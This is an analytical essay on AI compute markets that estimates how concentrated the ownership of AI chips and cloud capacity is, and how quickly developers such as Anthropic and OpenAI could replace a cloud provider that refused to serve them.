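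In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The model learned from a trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 10²² operations. Grok 4 took around 8,000 times as many. INTELLECT-1 was an early attempt, and later runs could be larger, but it shows only that training over the internet works at a scale far below the frontier.

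The large companies have gone further with their own networks. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had connected its sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin to work as one system. This is evidence that a developer's chips don't all have to be in one place, but it does little to help a developer trying to leave Microsoft, which owns the connection and controls both sites. To reduce a provider's power, a developer would need to combine different companies' sites over fast enough links.

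The developer would also need many sites. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training run in two years' time would use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, holds the equivalent of about 121,000. Losing any one site would hardly matter, which is the attraction of using many, but the developer would first have to find 21 that were all available at the same time.

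Cheaper training could also let developers avoid relying on the large cloud providers. Meyers and Bourreau point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which produced a strong model at low cost, partly by training on other models' outputs. They argue that spending is moving away from initial training and towards fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and inference, which smaller clouds can handle. They are probably right about inference, because each user's request needs only a small part of a data centre, so a developer can divide the work among many providers. But dividing the work doesn't reduce the total number of chips needed, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of them.

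More efficient training methods don't necessarily help a developer with too few chips keep up, either. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A developer with only a third of the chips it planned on would reach its target about a year late. By then, rivals with the same methods and all their chips would have moved ahead. Frontier training runs have kept growing even as methods improved, because developers have used the savings to train better models. Anthropic's commitments, some of which last until 2033, suggest that it expects to keep needing far more computing.

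Distributed and cheaper training could therefore help a company that is content to stay slightly behind the frontier. For a company that wants to lead, the argument holds only if training across many owners' sites becomes nearly as efficient as training in one place, at a scale thousands of times larger than INTELLECT-1's.

### Five questions of fact

Nobody in this debate disputes that a cloud provider can lock out its own customer. The disagreement is over five questions about what happens next.

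1. How concentrated is the supply? A provider has far more power over a developer if only two or three others could host a large part of its work than if ten could.
2. How fast can a developer replace a lost provider? The longer the gap, the more a single refusal matters.
3. Is cloud capacity itself scarce, or is the shortage in the chips and electricity behind it? If it is behind the cloud, the companies that control those inputs may be able to overrule a provider's decision.
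4. Would a provider refuse a frontier developer? The answer may differ between Microsoft, which could absorb the loss, and Oracle, which might not.
5. Can a government make providers refuse together? If it can, a developer can't escape by having several suppliers, and a provider's reluctance to lose a customer matters much less.

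## How concentrated the supply is

The five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But a developer looking for a new provider needs to know how many of these companies could take on a large part of its work.

### Who owns the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI divides each chip maker's revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then assigns the chips to buyers. Nvidia sells most of them, and it has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Drawing on financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides up, Epoch AI puts Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta at 13%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7 to 8%. To account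 for the discounts these companies get, it assumes they receive 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or the start of 2025, so the split for 2025 is partly extrapolation. Epoch AI could check the estimates for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending, but this works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips. The method also counts a chip as owned once its maker books the sale, which can be months before it starts running. Epoch AI thinks only about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025.

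The 71% and 63% replace Epoch AI's earlier figures of about two-thirds and 60%. Epoch AI probably changed its estimate of who bought which chips, because both figures rose and new purchases would have raised only the later one. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, so its latest figure is for the end of 2025. The share may have fallen since then, because Nvidia reported that its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026.

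Google has by far the largest fleet of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the fleet is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and that TPUs account for nearly 4 million of those 5 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has about 4%.

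Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of every company's squared market share. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

For the world's AI chips, a rough set of shares is 25% for Google, 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon, 11% for Meta, 6% for Oracle, 4% for CoreWeave and 3% for SpaceXAI. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are reconstructions from Epoch AI's estimates of their chip purchases, so each could be off by a few points. The calculation is:

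0.25² + 0.17² + 0.12² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.04² + 0.03² ≈ 0.12

The remaining owners are too small to add much. The result is about what eight equal owners would give, and other plausible splits between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle barely change it. By this measure, the supply isn't highly concentrated.

But the index doesn't account for how much a single customer needs. On the shares above, only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned more than the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and Meta had no cloud business. CoreWeave's fleet was about half of what OpenAI used. If Microsoft had refused OpenAI, Google and Amazon would have been the only other cloud providers with enough chips to take over all of its work, and both were already using their chips for something else. OpenAI would more likely have had to combine capacity from several providers.

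The market for ordinary cloud services is more concentrated than the ownership of AI chips. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an investigation in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5 to 10%. Taking the middle of each range gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.25, the same as a market split equally among four companies. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year, partly because of technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out of them. The inquiry group recommended that the authority investigate Amazon and Microsoft under its newer digital-markets powers, which would let it impose rules of conduct on them.

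These findings, like Corrigan's market shares, mostly concern ordinary business software, so they provide little information about frontier developers. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI are very important to OpenAI or Anthropic but barely appear in the British data.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud provider's in its ownership figures, but as the developer's in its separate September 2026 estimates of use. For example, a TPU that Google rents to Anthropic counts toward Google's total in the ownership figures and toward Anthropic's in the estimates of use.

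| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

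The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind, not OpenAI, may have been the largest user. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, but Google hasn't said how much of its fleet goes to DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses between a third and two-thirds of Google's running chips, and admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error there because OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked.

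Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold. Some of the other 70% had not yet been installed. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran advertising and recommendation systems, which Google and Meta use on a huge scale. An owner could in principle move some of these chips to a developer that another provider had refused. Google, for example, would have to take them from its own products or other customers, so it would presumably want a high price.

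### Fewer chip makers than chip owners

A developer also has to find chips that its software can run on. The shares in this table are approximate and based on Epoch AI's estimates of sales and fleets.

| Chip maker | Share of computing power, end of 2025 | Who rents the chips out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About two-thirds | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and most other neoclouds |
| Google (TPU) | Nearly a fifth | Google |
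| Amazon (Trainium) | About 5% | Amazon |
| AMD | About 5% | Mainly Microsoft and Oracle |
| Huawei | A few per cent | Chinese providers |

The Herfindahl index for chip makers is about 0.46, equivalent to just over two equal companies, compared with eight for chip owners. This gives some support to the view that chip makers hold the real power. But Nvidia's large share also makes it easier for a developer to change clouds, because every large cloud provider offers Nvidia chips. OpenAI, for example, runs mostly on them.

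At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's AI chips, measured by power, and only Amazon rents out Trainium chips. Google and Amazon don't offer AMD's AI chips because they decided that too few customers wanted them. Google's TPUs are becoming somewhat easier to get outside its cloud, because Broadcom, which helps design them, has begun selling them directly to Anthropic. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of TPUs for 2026, or about 600,000 chips, which would be 10 to 20% of the year's expected production.

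### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is the most detailed public record of one developer's suppliers. Anthropic filed it publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Press reports based on it, or on an earlier draft, give totals ranging from $390 billion to $901 billion.

The lowest total is the $389.9 billion that Herrera reported, which is the sum of four figures in the October filing: $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the first three are take-or-pay minimums, while the SpaceXAI figure is a maximum. Calling the sum "at least $389.9 billion" is therefore wrong.

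Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's planned spending at $542 billion to $567 billion. That is $417 billion in commitments to various providers, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. But Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceXAI from May onwards, so either the date is wrong or the sum leaves out those contracts.

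A few days before the public filing, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported a total of up to $750 billion from a draft of the prospectus, including up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. The amendments then gave official totals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports $895.4 billion for all computing and infrastructure from the first amendment, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports $900.9 billion from the second.

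The latest total is the best of these measures of Anthropic's overall obligations, but a bad measure of what Anthropic has now. About half of the money falls due after 2030. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment was for arrangements that someone could cancel or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site.

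The individual commitments give a better idea of who matters to Anthropic.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
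| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Depends on finance | – |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may cancel | – |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | $1.7 billion |

The Nscale and Lambda entries come from Nick Patience, a technology analyst, who wrote in November that Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing its site. Akamai, better known for delivering web content, disclosed its own contract, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found no mention of Akamai in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic may have other suppliers that neither side has named. The seven in the table total about $488 billion. Much of the other spending is for chips and buildings that Anthropic will lease for its own data centres.

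Among the four largest suppliers, Google has 31% of total contract dollars, SpaceXAI 30%, Amazon 28% and Microsoft 11%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of 0.28, equivalent to between three and four equal suppliers. But a ten-year contract has a larger total than a three-year contract for the same capacity. Measured by average dollars per year, SpaceXAI's share rises to 52% and the index to 0.36, equivalent to fewer than three equal suppliers.

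Actual spending also suggests that supply is concentrated. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from a company it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, about half of this spending went to SpaceX.

SpaceXAI became this important quickly. In May it was due $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October it was due about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

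SpaceXAI's share of Anthropic's computing power is probably lower than its share of the bill. The Next Web reported that the original $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or about $5.30 per chip-hour. A survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI uses found that three-year rentals in August 2025 ranged from $1.30 an hour for an H100 to $3.96 for the much faster GB300. Prices may have risen since, but Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing costs significantly more than its long-term contracts.

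Which supplier is Anthropic's largest therefore depends on the measure. Amazon was probably the largest at the end of 2025, judging by the chips in use. SpaceXAI was probably the largest by spending in the third quarter of 2026, and Google is the largest by long-term commitments. The chips now running are the best measure for estimating what a refusal would do next month, and current spending can be used if nothing better is available. SpaceXAI accounts for only 13% of the $900.9 billion, but losing it in late 2026 could have deprived Anthropic of close to half of its computing power.

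Microsoft, by contrast, had no capacity to withdraw under its $44.9 billion contract in the third quarter, because the contract began only in November 2026. It also couldn't withdraw GPU capacity rented from other companies that hadn't yet arrived, and it told investors in October that some of this capacity was late, as Sean reports.

### OpenAI's suppliers

The figures for OpenAI come mostly from its suppliers. Its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion, and it accounted for at least $218 billion of Microsoft's backlog in June 2026. OpenAI also signed a contract with Amazon in November 2025, initially worth $38 billion over seven years. By these figures, Oracle looks like OpenAI's most important supplier.

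Microsoft still appears to be OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, judging by current payments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion per quarter. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September, if dasTECHNO's report is correct. Part of that was probably a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent, and the third quarter may have cost more than average because OpenAI's spending has been growing. Even so, Microsoft probably supplied more than half of the computing power OpenAI paid for. That share alone would put the Herfindahl index for OpenAI's suppliers above 0.25.

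Oracle is catching up. Its largest site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, grew from the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s in September 2025 to about 510,000 in March 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. CoreWeave is much smaller. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of its roughly $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which puts OpenAI's payments at about $400 million.

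OpenAI's suppliers also depend on one another. Because Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, some of the computing power OpenAI gets from Microsoft may come from CoreWeave's data centres. If so, CoreWeave could disrupt more of OpenAI's work than its direct contract with OpenAI suggests. In Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, but the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site.

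## How fast a developer could replace a lost provider

A developer that loses a provider may have to adapt its software to different chips. It may also have to either find someone with spare capacity, sign a contract and connect the new machines, or have a data centre built. It can do much of this work at the same time, so the total time depends mostly on the slowest task. In late 2026, that is usually finding enough chips that are already running, and rarely adapting the software.

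### What ties a model to a chip

Developers write most of a model's code in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which works with many kinds of chip. A compiler then translates the code into instructions for one kind of chip. XLA is Google's compiler for TPUs. AMD's compiler is part of ROCm, a software package that also includes tools for speeding up training and inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). If compilers translated code perfectly, moving a model to another kind of chip would be easy.

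Engineers write the most heavily used operations by hand, as short programs called kernels. A kernel sets out which numbers sit in the chip's small, fast memory and in what order the chip works through them. A kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, won't run on a TPU, and a direct translation may run slowly because the TPU's memory is arranged differently. A developer whose kernels run at half speed needs twice as many chips to do the same work.

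The links between chips differ too. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, any GPU can send data to any other at full speed. A TPU connects directly to only a few neighbours, so data for a distant chip passes through others. Engineers divide a large model among chips to suit these links, and a division that works well on one system can leave chips on another waiting for data.

Chips and compilers also round numbers differently, which caused errors in Anthropic's models in 2025. The models calculated the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. The numbers 0.4001 and 0.4005, for example, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable sometimes gave different results,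 and that token dropped out of the candidates.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and put in a workaround. They did not fix the rounding error until August 2025, when they also removed the workaround. It had been hiding a different fault, in which a fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong answers, but only for certain models and batch sizes. Whether this fault appeared also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

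Two other faults appeared in the same month. A wrong setting on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. A routing error sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The chips didn't cause the routing error. But Anthropic was serving its models on Trainium, Nvidia and TPU chips, and the faults showed up differently on each, so no single cause was apparent from the complaints. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and the repairs continued into mid-September.

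Anthropic was already using all three kinds of chip at scale when this happened. A developer switching providers in a hurry would have less time to test and would probably have more of these faults. They would be worse in training, where there are no users to report problems and a rounding error might spoil weeks of work before anyone noticed.

### What portability costs

Anthropic has already done most of the work needed to move its computing jobs between providers. Forlini reports that it has built a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of its cloud providers, whether Trainium, TPU, Nvidia GPU or AMD GPU. Anthropic says the layer took years of significant investment to build. If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic, the company would have to move work off Trainium, which only Amazon rents out, but it already knows how to use the chips it would move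 to. OpenAI needs such a system less because it runs mostly on Nvidia chips, which every large cloud offers.

AI is also making the work much faster. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X chip, which previously took up to 12 months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Claude wrote almost all of the kernels. The result reached a usable level of performance, according to *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (快科技, 2026).

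Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, had probably described the same exercise at an AMD conference in July. According to a Chinese news report by 李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the team had expected a big project, but one engineer left Claude working on a single AMD rack over a weekend and on Monday had a graph showing that performance had risen the whole time.

This is strong evidence that serving a model on a new chip no longer takes a year, though it covers only prompt processing, the first part of answering a request. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, which puts more strain on memory. Training on tens of thousands of chips also needs reliable communication between racks, which a test on one rack can't show. Meta has been moving training to AMD chips after years of writing software for Nvidia's, partly to avoid being locked in to one supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*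 (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which describes that work, has nearly 60 authors, so the move clearly took a large team.

For a developer that already supports several kinds of chip, software work would probably delay serving its models by days or weeks. A large training run on an unfamiliar chip might take a few months to prepare.

### How OpenAI found other suppliers

OpenAI's history shows how slowly a developer's suppliers change even when none of them refuses to serve it. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres in June 2024, but as an extension of Microsoft's cloud, so it still needed Microsoft's agreement.

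The exclusivity ended in January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre programme with Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy from another provider only if Microsoft declined to supply it. OpenAI signed with CoreWeave in March, added Google over the next few months, and in July agreed with Oracle on a further 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed with Amazon within a week.

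Getting new capacity took much longer than signing the contracts. In Abilene, construction began in June 2024 and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025. By March 2026, 21 months after construction began, the site had computing power equal to 29% of what OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. A year after their first contract, CoreWeave's direct sales to OpenAI were only about 3% of OpenAI's average quarterly computing budget. Amazon was quicker because it already had chips running. It said OpenAI would start using them immediately and that all of the initial contract's capacity would be in place by the end of 2026.

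OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and Microsoft remained its main supplier. If other suppliers provided a fifth of that capacity by the end of the year, their share alone would have equaled about 60% of OpenAI's total capacity a year earlier. A fast-growing developer can therefore add a lot of capacity from other suppliers while its main supplier's share falls only slowly.

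OpenAI kept Microsoft while adding other suppliers, so it could wait for better sites and prices. A developer that had just lost Microsoft would search harder and pay more. It would also have less bargaining power, because other providers would know it needed a replacement.

### How soon new suppliers deliver

Anthropic signed with several new suppliers in 2026, and the waiting times vary from weeks to well over a year.

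| Developer and supplier | Agreement | First capacity | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Amazon | November 2025 | November 2025 | Days for the first chips, about a year for the last |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | May 2026 | May 2026 | Weeks |
| Anthropic and AMD | July 2026 | First half of 2027 | 5 to 11 months |
| Anthropic and Nscale | August 2026 | End of 2027 | About 16 months |

SpaceXAI could deliver quickly because it already had finished data centres and was willing to let a competitor use them. Within five months of the first contract, SpaceXAI probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's spending on computing. This is the best evidence that a developer can replace a lot of capacity in under half a year. But it depended on a seller with hundreds of thousands of spare chips, and there may not be another seller like that.

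Getting computing quickly was also expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss to the short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

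Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers up to two gigawatts of the new MI450 chip. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027 (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). AMD sells chips, so Anthropic also needs data centers to house them. The commitment depends on financing and other terms that the two companies still have to settle.

Nscale is renting Anthropic about 460 megawatts at a campus in West Virginia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reports that Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March and withdrew in the summer, which made the site available to Anthropic. Even with a site and a willing landlord, Anthropic will get its first chips only at the end of 2027, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. Nscale must also find financing for the work, and has promised only to use its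 best efforts.

Anthropic was searching so widely for computing capacity that it signed a deal with Volta, a cloud startup that had launched about a week before the deal became public on 4 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). The deal covers 133 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at a site in Norway, according to the news site Forkast. A supplier that new probably had little running capacity to offer, so the deal would not have helped in an emergency that August.

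These waits fit Anthropic's usual practice of procuring computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. A long list of contracts can therefore overstate how well a developer could cope if a provider refused to serve it. Only about 2% by value of Anthropic's cancellable or conditional commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers who depend on borrowed money may deliver late, deliver less, or not deliver at all.

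### Building a data centre, and Anthropic Direct

The first Colossus, in Memphis, is the fastest-built large AI data centre that is well known. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had built it, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, and had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. It saved time by using an empty factory and by running gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Nvidia also cooperated in getting it the chips. The original 100,000 chips needed about 145 megawatts of IT power.

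Bigger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt-scale campuses take from about one year to nearly four years after construction starts to reach a gigawatt. These campuses open one building at a time, so a developer can use part of a campus long before it is finished. Amazon announced its New Carlisle campus in April 2024, was running hundreds of thousands of chips there for Anthropic by October 2025, and had about a gigawatt there in November 2026.

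A developer that began building on the day it lost a provider would therefore get no computing capacity from the new buildings for several months, and probably not much for a year. Buildings already under way are more useful, which is part of the reason for Anthropic Direct. In this programme, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in data centres run day to day by other companies, which also find the land, power and buildings.

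Anthropic secures the buildings early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. If one chip supplier failed to deliver, Anthropic could in principle fill the space with another's chips and avoid the wait for a new building. But racks differ in their power and cooling needs, so the builders would have to plan for a switch.

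Anthropic's Direct programme must have started before 30 September 2026, which is roughly when Forlini writes that the company began signing Direct agreements. According to Global Data Center Hub, the first Direct site began operating this year, and by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Those leases begin between 2026 and 2028, so Direct is still small compared with what Anthropic rents from cloud providers. Anthropic intends to use Direct to replace expensive short-term rentals as sites open.

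Direct reduces the leverage cloud providers gain from being able to refuse service, but Anthropic still depends on other companies. The company that runs the site could cut the power, and a lender could reclaim the chips after a missed payment. Some of Anthropic's existing suppliers are also helping to finance the programme. Forlini lists up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If Google or Amazon turned against Anthropic, Anthropic might lose some of its replacement capacity as well as that company's cloud services.

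### Training and serving recover at different speeds

Anthropic splits each copy of a model across tens of chips or more, and each copy can answer users independently. Suppose a copy takes 50 chips. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power and Nvidia GB200s has about 4,800 chips, enough for 95 copies. A developer could therefore restore its service gradually, using small sites from many providers.

A frontier training run is hard to spread across sites, so a developer that had replaced all its lost capacity with smaller clusters might still have to wait for a single provider with a large enough cluster. In the meantime, it could use the smaller clusters for experiments and for training smaller models.

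Moving the model takes little time if the developer has kept a copy elsewhere. The saved state of a training run for a trillion-parameter model might take up 16 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer in about 21 minutes. Large collections of video or user data could take weeks. If the only copy is with the provider that closed the account, the developer may have to start again.

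A developer can also choose which part of its work to cut. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. If serving customers took exactly a third of its computing capacity and Anthropic lost half of the total, it could keep serving everyone with almost no disruption. The capacity left for research would fall from two-thirds of the original total to one-sixth, a loss of three-quarters.

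OpenAI had less room for this in 2025, when it split its computing about equally between research and inference. If it had lost half of its capacity, serving every customer would have left nothing for research. It would probably have cut both, for example by limiting free users rather than paying ones, because it would have needed revenue to pay for replacement chips.

### How long replacement would take

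A growing developer recovers partly by waiting, because its other suppliers keep delivering capacity it has already ordered. Suppose it loses a share *s* of its computing power and the rest grows by a factor of *g* each year. It is back to its old level after *t* years, where

(1 − s) × gᵗ = 1, so t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g).

OpenAI's recent growth gives a *g* of about 3. The table also shows the result for a developer that only doubles each year. The last column is a rough judgement that allows for emergency rentals, which shorten the wait, and late deliveries, which lengthen it.

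| Share of computing power lost | Recovery if the rest triples yearly | Recovery if the rest doubles yearly | Likely range in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 5 months | 2 to 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 12 months | 5 to 15 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 24 months | 1 to 2.5 years |

The lower limit of five months for replacing half of a developer's compute comes from Anthropic's experience with SpaceXAI. Serving would tend to recover near the short end of each range, and the largest training runs near the long end or later. If several providers refused together, the developer would lose their combined share and have fewer sellers to turn to, so recovery might take longer than even the long end of the range.

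A developer that loses half of its capacity and then triples what remains each year needs about eight months to return to its old level. A rival growing at the same rate doubles its capacity in that time, so to catch up, the developer would have to add chips faster than its rivals for a while.

OpenAI could lose CoreWeave's direct service with little disruption, but losing Microsoft, which probably supplies more than half of its computing power, could set it back by a year or more. Anthropic would probably need most of a year to replace SpaceXAI, unless Direct sites or another large seller supplied replacement capacity sooner.

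All of these examples involve developers that were adding suppliers, and a sudden loss might go differently. The ranges would be too long if a developer lost a quarter of its capacity and recovered to its old level within a month, which could happen if failing neoclouds left many finished data centres without tenants. They would be too short if a developer lost a tenth and was still below its old level six months later. The assumption most likely to be wrong is the rate of capacity growth. If a developer's remaining capacity grew by only 50% a year, growth alone would take about 20 months to replace a lost half. The contract between Anthropic and SpaceXAI may provide a real test, since either side can give notice to end it from early 2027.

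## Whether cloud capacity is the scarce input

How quickly a developer can replace a lost cloud provider depends partly on what is in short supply. If TSMC can't make enough chips, a developer that builds its own data centre will be short of them too, and the cloud providers are only passing on the shortage. If chips are plentiful but only cloud providers have the buildings and power to run them, the providers own the scarce input, and their refusal to serve a developer does more damage.

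### How much of the world's AI computing frontier developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, including 10 to 15% used by OpenAI. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generators, scientific models, and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook or YouTube.

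Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from disclosed power capacity, then checked the estimate against reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It had good data on xAI's sites and a rougher idea of Anthropic's capacity, and it estimated the three companies' combined capacity at under 4 million H100-equivalents. It guessed that DeepMind and Meta's lab each used about half of their parent companies' chips, which comes to another 15% of the world total.

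The world total is uncertain too, because some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold weren't yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, but if it takes six, only 12 million were. Epoch AI's September estimates put the five developers' total at about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher figure and 51% of the lower one. So "less than half" holds only if owners install chips fairly quickly. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. The May analysis also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which could add as much as 5% of the world total.

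The developers' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and that those growth rates continue. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If all five developers' share grew that fast from 38%, they would be using all of the world's computing power by the first half of 2029.

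The five developers may reach the limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings from November that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the five developers' computing power quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would reach the limit in early 2028. The actual date is probably later, because some of the extra spending went on higher prices rather than more computing power.

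Once developers reach the limit, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

### Outbidding other users

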